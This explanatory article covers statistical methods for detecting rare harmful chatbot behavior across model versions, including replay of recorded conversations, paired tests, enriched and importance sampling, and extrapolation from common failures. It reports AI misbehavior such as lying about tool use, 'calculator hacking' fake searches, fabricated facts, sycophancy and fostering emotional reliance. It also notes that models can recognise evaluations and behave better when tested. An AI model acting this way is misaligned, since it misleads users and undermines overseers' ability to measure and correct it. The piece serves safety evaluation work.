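Always-valid tests come with confidence intervals that remain correct whenever the test stops, but these are wider than ordinary intervals. For a split of 60 to 30, the interval for the ratio that matches the evenly spread bets runs from just above 1 to about 4.2, while an ordinary 95% interval, valid only at a planned sample size, runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Heyse and colleagues instead adjusted the vaccine trial's final estimate, interval and p-value for its stopping rules.

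A Bayesian prior can also reduce the exaggeration by pulling estimates toward the size of effects in past tests. In Spotify's simulations, a prior based on suitable past experiments gave the most accurate estimates of any method, but a prior based only on past winners, or on a mixture of unrelated experiments, made estimates worse. Spotify says a good prior can require more than 200 past experiments, and few companies will have that many tests of one severe chatbot harm.

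## Replaying recorded conversations through both versions

An A/B test can find a harm only after some users have experienced it. Replay avoids this because no user reads the new replies. A company takes recorded conversations, has the new version regenerate the next reply, and counts the bad ones.

### How OpenAI's replay study worked

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The procedure has five steps:

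1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old version. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new version write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Label every reply with a fixed judge for each tracked behavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare the two rates.

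For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviors, from hateful content to lying about tools. They registered their first forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the real rates.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect a test and behave better than usual. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost all conversations from ordinary evaluations as tests.

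### How well the forecasts matched real traffic

The study compared replay with "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already uses these prompts in launch decisions. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of those, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

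The gap between 92% and 54% is less reliable than it looks. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties on extremism because no model had given a bad reply, and the study counted ties as wrong. Replay got extremism right all three times, but in two of those cases its forecasts correspond to about one event with the old version and two with the new one in 200,000 conversations, an order that chance could easily have reversed.

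Predicting the size of a rate was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
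| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay estimated the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but missed a more than twofold rise in emotional reliance. The row on delusional beliefs is also useful for the earlier example of bad replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania, which used an assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 messages. If the true rate is nearer 5 in 100,000, detecting a doubling takes about 470,000 replies per arm instead of 2.35 million.

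Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors. Many rates had hardly moved, so assuming no change was already accurate for those behaviors. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company cares most about these behaviors, but it learns which ones they are only after release.

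The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking (the fake searches described earlier), whose real rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about 3.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. A faithful replay should reproduce the real rate, apart from chance variation, but this one did not. Most of the error therefore came from the replay environment rather than from differences between the conversations people had with the two models. The researchers suspect the sampling software, which differed from the software that serves users, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI puts the median error across all the deployments at 1.5-fold and the worst errors at roughly ten times that.

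An environment that suppresses a behavior also reduces power. If replay reproduces only one in 20 events for both versions, the rate ratio may still be right, but the comparison needs 20 times as many conversations for the same power.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a coding agent may edit files or call live systems hundreds of times in one session. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in these cases. They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

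Outside researchers can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were much worse for behaviors tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

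### Where the 0.003% threshold comes from

The study also predicted that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new behavior that occurred at least 10 times in the post-release sample of about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most 10 such behaviors to find. They accepted a 5% chance that any behavior above the 0.003% threshold would occur fewer than 10 times in the sample.

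Dividing 5% among 10 behaviors leaves 0.5% for each. A behavior with an expected count of 20 will occur fewer than 10 times about 0.5% of the time. An expected count of 20 in 700,000 is a rate of 0.00286%. The audit found nothing new, as predicted.

The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for the same sample, but only for a behavior that someone would recognize the first time it occurred. The audit's threshold depends heavily on the assumption about the audit, which only one case supports. In that case, the audit would have found calculator hacking before release if it had been run on a replay of GPT-5.1, but that behavior was fairly common. The threshold also depends on sample size, and for a replay of 200,000 conversations it would be 0.01%, or 20 conversations.

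### Why both versions need the same traffic

Rates of misbehavior change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. Switching models had the larger effect only for the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile.

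Changes in what users talk about are one possible reason for the variation, but OpenAI was also updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those weeks. Some of the variation must be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations a week, so a steady rate of 10 events per 100,000 would produce an average of 5 a week, and the counts in two such weeks would differ at least twofold more than a third of the time.

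A significance test comparing conversations before and after a version switch accounts for chance, but not for changes in traffic or system prompts. Suppose a news story raises the rate of some behavior from 10 to 15 per 100,000 conversations in the week a company switches versions. With a million conversations before the switch and a million after, the company would count about 100 events and then 150 (p = 0.002), and would wrongly attribute the increase to the new version. In an A/B test, both arms get the same week's traffic, so both rates rise to 15 and the story creates no difference between them.

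Replay gives the same protection if both versions answer the same conversations in the same environment. Replaying only the new version and using the old version's recorded replies as the control saves money, but it can produce a false difference, as happened with harassment. GPT-5.2 had a real rate of 56.0 per 100,000 and replaying GPT-5.4 gave a forecast of 36.5, which looks like a fall of a third. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2 as well, its rate was only 37.6, almost the same as GPT-5.4's. After release, GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's.

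OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to compare the two models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, nearly always at low severity. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra got roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. If Sol's flag rate were 0.01%, Sol would have about 5 flags and Astra 2 or 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If Sol's rate were 1%, the counts would be about 540 and 270, and chance could not explain the difference.

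### McNemar's test for paired replies

When both versions answer the same prompt, the two outcomes form a pair. Only pairs in which one reply is fine and the other is bad help show which version is worse. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only these pairs.

Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new version fails, and c the number on which only the old version fails. If the two versions are equally likely to fail, each of these b + c prompts is like a fair coin toss, so the exact test is the same as the earlier coin comparison, with b and c replacing the event counts in the two arms.

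Comparing replay with challenging prompts gives a small example, since both methods predicted the same 13 changes. Both were right on 7 and wrong on 1, and only replay was right on the other 5. A 5-to-0 split has a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so the difference between replay's 92% accuracy and the 54% for challenging prompts is not quite significant. The evidence is even weaker than that, because the same behaviors appear several times among the 13 changes.

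Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a deterioration. With N prompts, its power is approximately:

power ≈ Φ(δ × √(N / f) − 1.645)

Here δ is the difference between the two versions' failure rates, f is the share of prompts on which their outcomes differ, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For 80% power, the number of prompts is:

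N ≈ 6.18 × f / δ²

In a two-sided test, 7.85 replaces 6.18. The formula is nearly the same as the one for two separate arms, except that f replaces p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Pairing therefore helps when the two versions usually succeed and fail on the same prompts.

Two versions of a model usually get the same result on most benchmark questions. In the Amazon experiments, a model typically answered about half the questions correctly, and a compressed copy got a different result on about 10% of all questions. The variance term would be about 0.5 if each version answered a separate sample of questions, compared with 0.1 if both answered the same ones, so pairing cuts the required number of questions by about four-fifths.

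The researchers used this method to detect a drop in accuracy of only 0.3 percentage points. They ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 20,282 questions, then ran it again while storing its working memory of the text at lower precision. Only the original was right on 453 questions, and only the lower-precision version was right on 395, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.025. If the researchers had ignored the fact that both versions answered the same questions, the p-value would have been about 0.28.

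By the power formula, a true drop of the observed size would reach significance about 64% of the time with this many questions, and 80% power would require roughly 32,000 questions. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of 0.050, at the significance threshold.

Different outcomes alone don't show that a model has changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same smaller model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong because of small rounding differences. The switches split 163 to 168 between the two directions, about as evenly as expected by chance.

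### Why pairing saves little when failures are rare

Pairing removes from the comparison the failures that both versions produce on the same prompt. If the versions fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and both fail on a share q of prompts, then exactly one fails on a share f = p₁ + p₂ − 2q. When failures are rare, pairing reduces the required sample size per version by a fraction of about 2q / (p₁ + p₂) compared with separate arms.

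Suppose that failures occur only on 1% of prompts, and that on those prompts the old version fails 10% of the time and the new one 20%. The overall failure rates are then 1 and 2 per 1,000. If the two versions fail independently on the risky prompts, both fail on 2% of them, or 0.2 per 1,000 overall. Pairing therefore reduces the required sample size by 0.4 / 3, or about 13%, so the company needs 20,400 pairs instead of 23,500 conversations per arm.

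The saving grows only if the same prompts nearly always cause a failure. In each row below, the overall rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000:

| Share of prompts that are risky | Failure rate there, old version | Failure rate there, new version | Pairs needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 23,200 | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 20,400 | 13% |
| 0.25% | 40% | 80% | 11,000 | 53% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 100% | 7,800 | 67% |

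Pairing reduces the number of replies needed by the same percentage when risky prompts are rarer, as long as the failure rates on them stay the same. If 0.1% of prompts are risky and the two versions fail on 10% and 20% of them, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the reduction is still about 13%. The company would need about 204,000 recorded conversations and 408,000 new replies. As in an ordinary test, it also has to allow for users who contributed several conversations.

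Replay lets a company ask for several replies to the same prompt, which is impossible with a live user. In the example with 1% of prompts at risk, 10 replies from each version would reduce the number of prompts needed from 20,400 to about 2,700, but increase the number of replies to generate and label from 41,000 to 55,000. This is worthwhile when recorded conversations are scarce, but not when labeling is the main cost. The analyst must average the labels for each prompt before comparing the versions because, as Kübler and colleagues point out, counting repeated answers as independent can make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding evidence.

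A better way to save work is to leave out prompts on which the versions are unlikely to differ. The Amazon team ran a model 10 times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 on which the outcome never changed. Leaving these out nearly halved the work and kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which compressed versions later differed from the original. In the illustration, the company could leave out 99% of the prompts without any loss if it knew which ones were risky. It rarely knows this, so it has to sample prompts that seem risky more often and correct for the oversampling afterward.

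### What replay cannot show

In OpenAI's study, replay ended after one new reply, so it couldn't show how a user would react to that reply. Every earlier reply also came from the old version. If that version had gently questioned a user's delusion for ten messages, the new one would start from a calmer conversation than its own replies would have produced.

A small shift in single replies can become a large one over a conversation. Suppose a delusion takes hold only if the chatbot endorses it five times in a row. If the old version has a 50% chance of endorsing it each time and the new version has a 60% chance, replay would show a rate ratio of 1.2. But the chance of five endorsements in a row would rise from 3.1% to 7.8%, a ratio of 2.5.

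Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is reassuring for the behaviors they measured, which a judge can see in one reply, but less so for patterns that take 30 exchanges to develop. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs conversations with deliberately difficult simulated users, who respond to what the model has just written.

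Replay also cannot measure thumbs ratings, return visits or effects on people's lives, and it assumes that people will use the new version as they used the old one. A more capable model may attract harder tasks, and a new tool may create risks that no recorded conversation contains. The ChatGPT sample also left out some current conversations: those of people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, those with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which some people may well choose for their most sensitive problems.

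Replay can't measure failures that are too rare for the sample. OpenAI says it couldn't expect to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. Detecting a doubling from that rate would take about 4.7 million conversations per arm, or about 4.1 million pairs with the 13% reduction in sample size.

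## Sampling where the behavior is likely and correcting for it

When failures are rare, a random sample consists almost entirely of conversations in which neither version would fail. A company can learn more from the same number of labels by oversampling conversations where failures are likely, which is called enriched sampling. It then has to correct for the oversampling to estimate the overall failure rate.

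### Dividing the labels between groups

In one of the replay examples, all failures occur on 1% of prompts, where the old version fails 10% of the time and the new one 20%. With random prompts, detecting this doubling takes about 23,500 per arm. If the company knows which prompts are risky and uses only those, the sample size formula gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196 prompts per arm

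In this illustrative calculation, enriched sampling cuts the number of replies to generate and label by a factor of 120. The company still has to search about 19,600 recorded conversations to find 196 risky prompts. A live A/B test would need that many conversations in each arm, so enriched sampling hardly reduces exposure.

If other prompts can fail too, the company samples each group separately and weights the results. Let W be a group's share of all traffic and p̂ the failure rate in the sample from that group:

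estimated overall rate = sum over groups of W × p̂

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. A more general version, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each conversation by 1 divided by its probability of being in the sample.

The best way to divide a fixed number of labels among groups is Neyman allocation, which dates from 1934 and is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Each group's share of the labels should be proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For a yes-or-no outcome, this product is W × √(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's size and p is its proportion of yes outcomes.

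Analysis Group's *YouTube’s VVR Methodology*, a statistical review of how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, gives an example from polling. Support for a proposal is 5% among nine-tenths of the population and 50% among the rest. A random sample of 200 people would include about 20 from the smaller group, but could easily include 16 or 25. Neyman's rule would take 41 of the 200 people from that group, which lowers the standard error of overall support from 2.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

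Suppose the old version also fails in 1 in 100,000 of the conversations outside the risky 1%. Those conversations account for only about 1% of its failures, but the rule assigns them half of the labels because they outnumber the risky ones 99 to 1.

The company also has to guess the standard deviations. A small first sample from the larger group will almost certainly contain no failures, so its estimated standard deviation will be zero, and a company that trusted this estimate would stop sampling from that group. *TS-Neyman* also warns of the opposite mistake, giving too many labels to a group whose early results vary a lot by chance.

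Guesses from a model have similar problems. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) runs a smaller model ten times on each prompt and uses that model's uncertainty to group the prompts and divide the labels among the groups. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that dividing labels by automatic scores can leave too few for a group whose outcomes still vary. In one system's highest-scoring group, people gave only 77% of the items a positive label. A fixed minimum number of labels per group ensures that the company samples every group, but a very small minimum is not enough, since the rules in that study already gave every group at least two.

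### Failures outside the expected group

Suppose risky conversations make up 1% of traffic, and the company labels 200 of them and 200 others in each arm. Each of the others represents about 1/200 of all traffic, 99 times as much as a risky one. If the old version fails in 20 of its risky conversations, the new version fails in 40, and neither fails in the others, the estimated overall rates are 1 and 2 per 1,000. If the old version also fails in one of its 200 other conversations, its estimate rises to about 6 per 1,000, and the new version appears to fail only a third as often.

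If there are no failures among the 200 others, the estimates look sensible, but the failure rate in the rest of the traffic is still poorly known. By the rule of three, it could be as high as 1.5%, 15 times the old version's estimated overall rate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 labels without a failure.

The new version may also fail in kinds of conversations where the old one did not. If it starts failing in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations, the overall rate doubles, but a comparison within the risky group shows no change. The 200 ordinary conversations have only an 18% chance of containing such a failure. More generally, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the enriched sample must cover every region where failures occur, and that designing it usually requires the information it is meant to provide.

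The company can still report that the rate of the behavior doubled from 10% to 20% on the risky prompts, which is often enough to stop a release. To claim that the new version is no worse overall, the company needs a large sample of prompts from outside the risky group.

### How content platforms estimate rare violations

Social media companies have the same problem with posts that break their rules. YouTube publishes a Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. Reviewers label a sample of views to estimate it.

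Pinterest uses risk scores to choose its sample, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Every day, the chance that the system draws an item is proportional to:

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even one with a risk score near zero. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimator divides each item's views by its probability of selection. The risk score therefore affects only which items the model labels. In simulations with a less accurate score, the estimates stayed nearly unbiased, but the confidence intervals widened by 27% to 63%.

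In three policy areas, this sampling yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. If a chatbot company achieved an elevenfold gain for a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the labels needed to detect a doubling would fall from 235,000 to about 21,000 per arm, provided the failures all had similar weights. The reduction matters most when clinicians do the labeling. A cheap judge can screen every conversation, as in two-stage labeling.

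Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. Dobi and colleagues varied the power to which they raised it in a simulation with 10,000 labels:

| Power of the risk score | Effect on the confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | Starting point |
| 1 | 46% narrower |
| 2 | A further 15% or so narrower |
| 4 | 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1 |

At a power of 4, the system draws almost only high-scoring items, and the few low-scoring ones have very large weights. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 10,000 labels were then equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones. In production, a few heavily weighted items can also dominate a day's estimate, so experts check the most influential violations before Pinterest accepts an unusual rise as real.

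With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. That is far more sensitive than any chatbot test described so far, but a 5% minimum detectable effect with 10,000 labels a day requires nearly 6,000 violations among the week's 70,000 labels. Few severe chatbot harms would be that common, even in an enriched sample.

Pinterest found it impractical to label a separate sample for every arm of every A/B test, and many small differences between arms would not have been significant. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes the company's alternative. Pinterest uses its daily labeled sample to estimate how likely an item with a given risk score is to be a violation, then applies those estimates to everything shown in each arm. It does this for about 100 experiments a day with no extra labels.

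The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same risk of harm in both arms. That is plausible when an experiment changes only which posts people see. But a new chatbot version writes new replies, so the same score could correspond to a different risk, just as a judge's errors can differ between arms.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

A chatbot may also answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first took one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 random replies to each:

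| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply | Requests with at least one, 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful replies may be judging errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1 reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply were safe. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's false flag rate was lower, at least on Olmo's replies, where it can't have averaged more than about 2 in 100,000.

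Drawing thousands of replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew replies from a variant of the model in which harmful replies are common. They then weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the real model is to write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the real model / probability under the variant)

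Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the variant 1 time in 5. Among 500 replies from the variant, about 100 will be harmful. If each harmful reply has a weight of 1/2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 replies drawn gives 1 in 10,000. If the 500 replies came directly from the real model, there would be no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

In practice the weights differ, and the estimate is less precise than in this ideal case. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and that 500 draws were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

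They also tested sycophancy in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading prompts. In one prompt, the user says that nine-to-five schedules are outdated and asks whether the model agrees. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy than with made-up facts, because sycophantic replies were rarer on these prompts.

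500 draws may not be enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from twice that. The reference estimates came from 10,000 direct draws, which would contain one harmful reply on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 95% interval for a single event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, so agreement with the reference doesn't show that an estimate is accurate to within a factor of two. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 on one prompt takes 235,000 direct draws from each version. A 10- to 20-fold reduction would leave 12,000 to 24,000, which is feasible for a few important prompts.

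The rate measured on one prompt is also a poor predictor of the rate on another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A company comparing two versions would need many prompts drawn from real traffic, because the new version could easily double the rate on one wording and halve it on another.

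Importance sampling also fails if the variant rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the real model gives. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no separate variant. It repeatedly cuts off a reply at some point, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors rare outcomes. They demonstrated the method by estimating how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is hard to read.

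*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum for the rate of harmful replies instead of an estimate. The method searches for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The true rate can't be lower than this total, whereas direct sampling that finds no harmful reply gives a minimum of zero. But to prove that a new version had doubled the rate, a company would also need a maximum for the old version.

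### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Another approach is to measure the failure rate under conditions where failures are common enough to count, then extrapolate to conditions where they are rare. A doubling changes the natural logarithm of the rate by 0.693, and detecting it with 80% power requires that difference to be at least 2.80 standard errors. If the errors for the two versions are independent and equally large, each estimated log rate can have a standard error of at most 0.175, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.19 in the rate.

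Anthropic's researchers tried to predict failures at the scale of real use from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given behavior. They converted these probabilities to a score and took the ten highest. Near the top, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line:

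log(share of queries above the score) ≈ a × score + b

Extending this line predicts how risky the riskiest query would be in a much larger set. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from a few shallow readings.

The researchers used tests with 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried.

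They also forecast the share of queries on which the behavior's probability exceeds a threshold, which is closer to the rate in an A/B test. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 to 7 on average. That is accurate enough to warn a company that a failure it has never seen will probably occur after launch, but not nearly accurate enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the errors and found that the method usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer mistake. It can predict too little when the test set misses a rare kind of query that often causes failures. Conversations with signs of psychosis or mania could easily be one. OpenAI estimates that such signs appear in 0.01% of messages, so a random test set of 900 messages would have a 91% chance of containing none, while 90,000 messages would contain about nine.

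*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* extrapolates across versions of a model instead of across queries. In its opening example, the researchers fine-tuned a model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and counted an ordinary, insecure comparison as a failure. They measured the failure rate in four variants where failures were common, plotted its logarithm, and extended the line back to the original and fine-tuned models. The resulting estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both models, using 4,096 runs, about 87 times fewer than direct counting took. The researchers attribute part of this accuracy to luck.

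In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri labeled runs at several points between a model and a less safe variant. The full ALE method extends this idea but needs labels from only one variant. It uses the probabilities of the failing replies to calculate how quickly failures become rarer closer to the original model. In 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4.

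Using the same labels for both versions cancels some of the error in the ratio between them. The benchmark of longer programs includes five pairs of versions with ALE estimates and direct counts for both. The ratios calculated from the estimates were off by factors of 1.1 to 3.8, with a median of 1.6. The true changes were between about 13-fold and 150-fold, so ALE identified the safer version every time, but errors of this size would usually hide a twofold change.

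Reweighting can also fail badly on the same benchmark. In one case, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low because the variant never produced the programs that made up the real model's failures. Its 95% interval was narrow and far from the true value, since an interval can't account for a kind of failure that is missing from the sample. In another case, a single rare failure had so much weight that the estimate was 11 times too high. Extrapolation did much better in both cases. However, the tests covered only Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, so extrapolation's accuracy for sycophancy or bad medical advice is unknown.

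### Why hard prompts give precise comparisons but not real rates

Companies already test new versions on prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them. If the old version fails on 8% of such prompts, detecting a doubling of that rate takes only about 255 prompts per version. OpenAI's test sets for sensitive conversations each contain more than 1,000 prompts.

These sets are good at showing that two versions differ on those prompts, but the size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update of GPT-5 allow a comparison:

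| Topic | Undesired replies on hard prompts, before and after | Reduction on hard prompts | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

Even the direction can differ, as it sometimes did in OpenAI's replay study.

With enriched sampling, the company knows each conversation's chance of selection and can reweight the results to match real traffic. It usually doesn't know what share of real traffic each prompt in a hard-prompt set represents, so it can't convert an 8% failure rate on the set into a rate for users.

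Choosing prompts on which the old version failed also favors the new one. Suppose each version always fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, and half of those prompts are the same for both. On a set made from the old version's failures, the old version fails every time and the new one fails half the time. The new version seems to have halved the failure rate, although both fail equally often in real traffic. The company can avoid this bias by selecting prompts by topic or risk score before looking at either version's replies.
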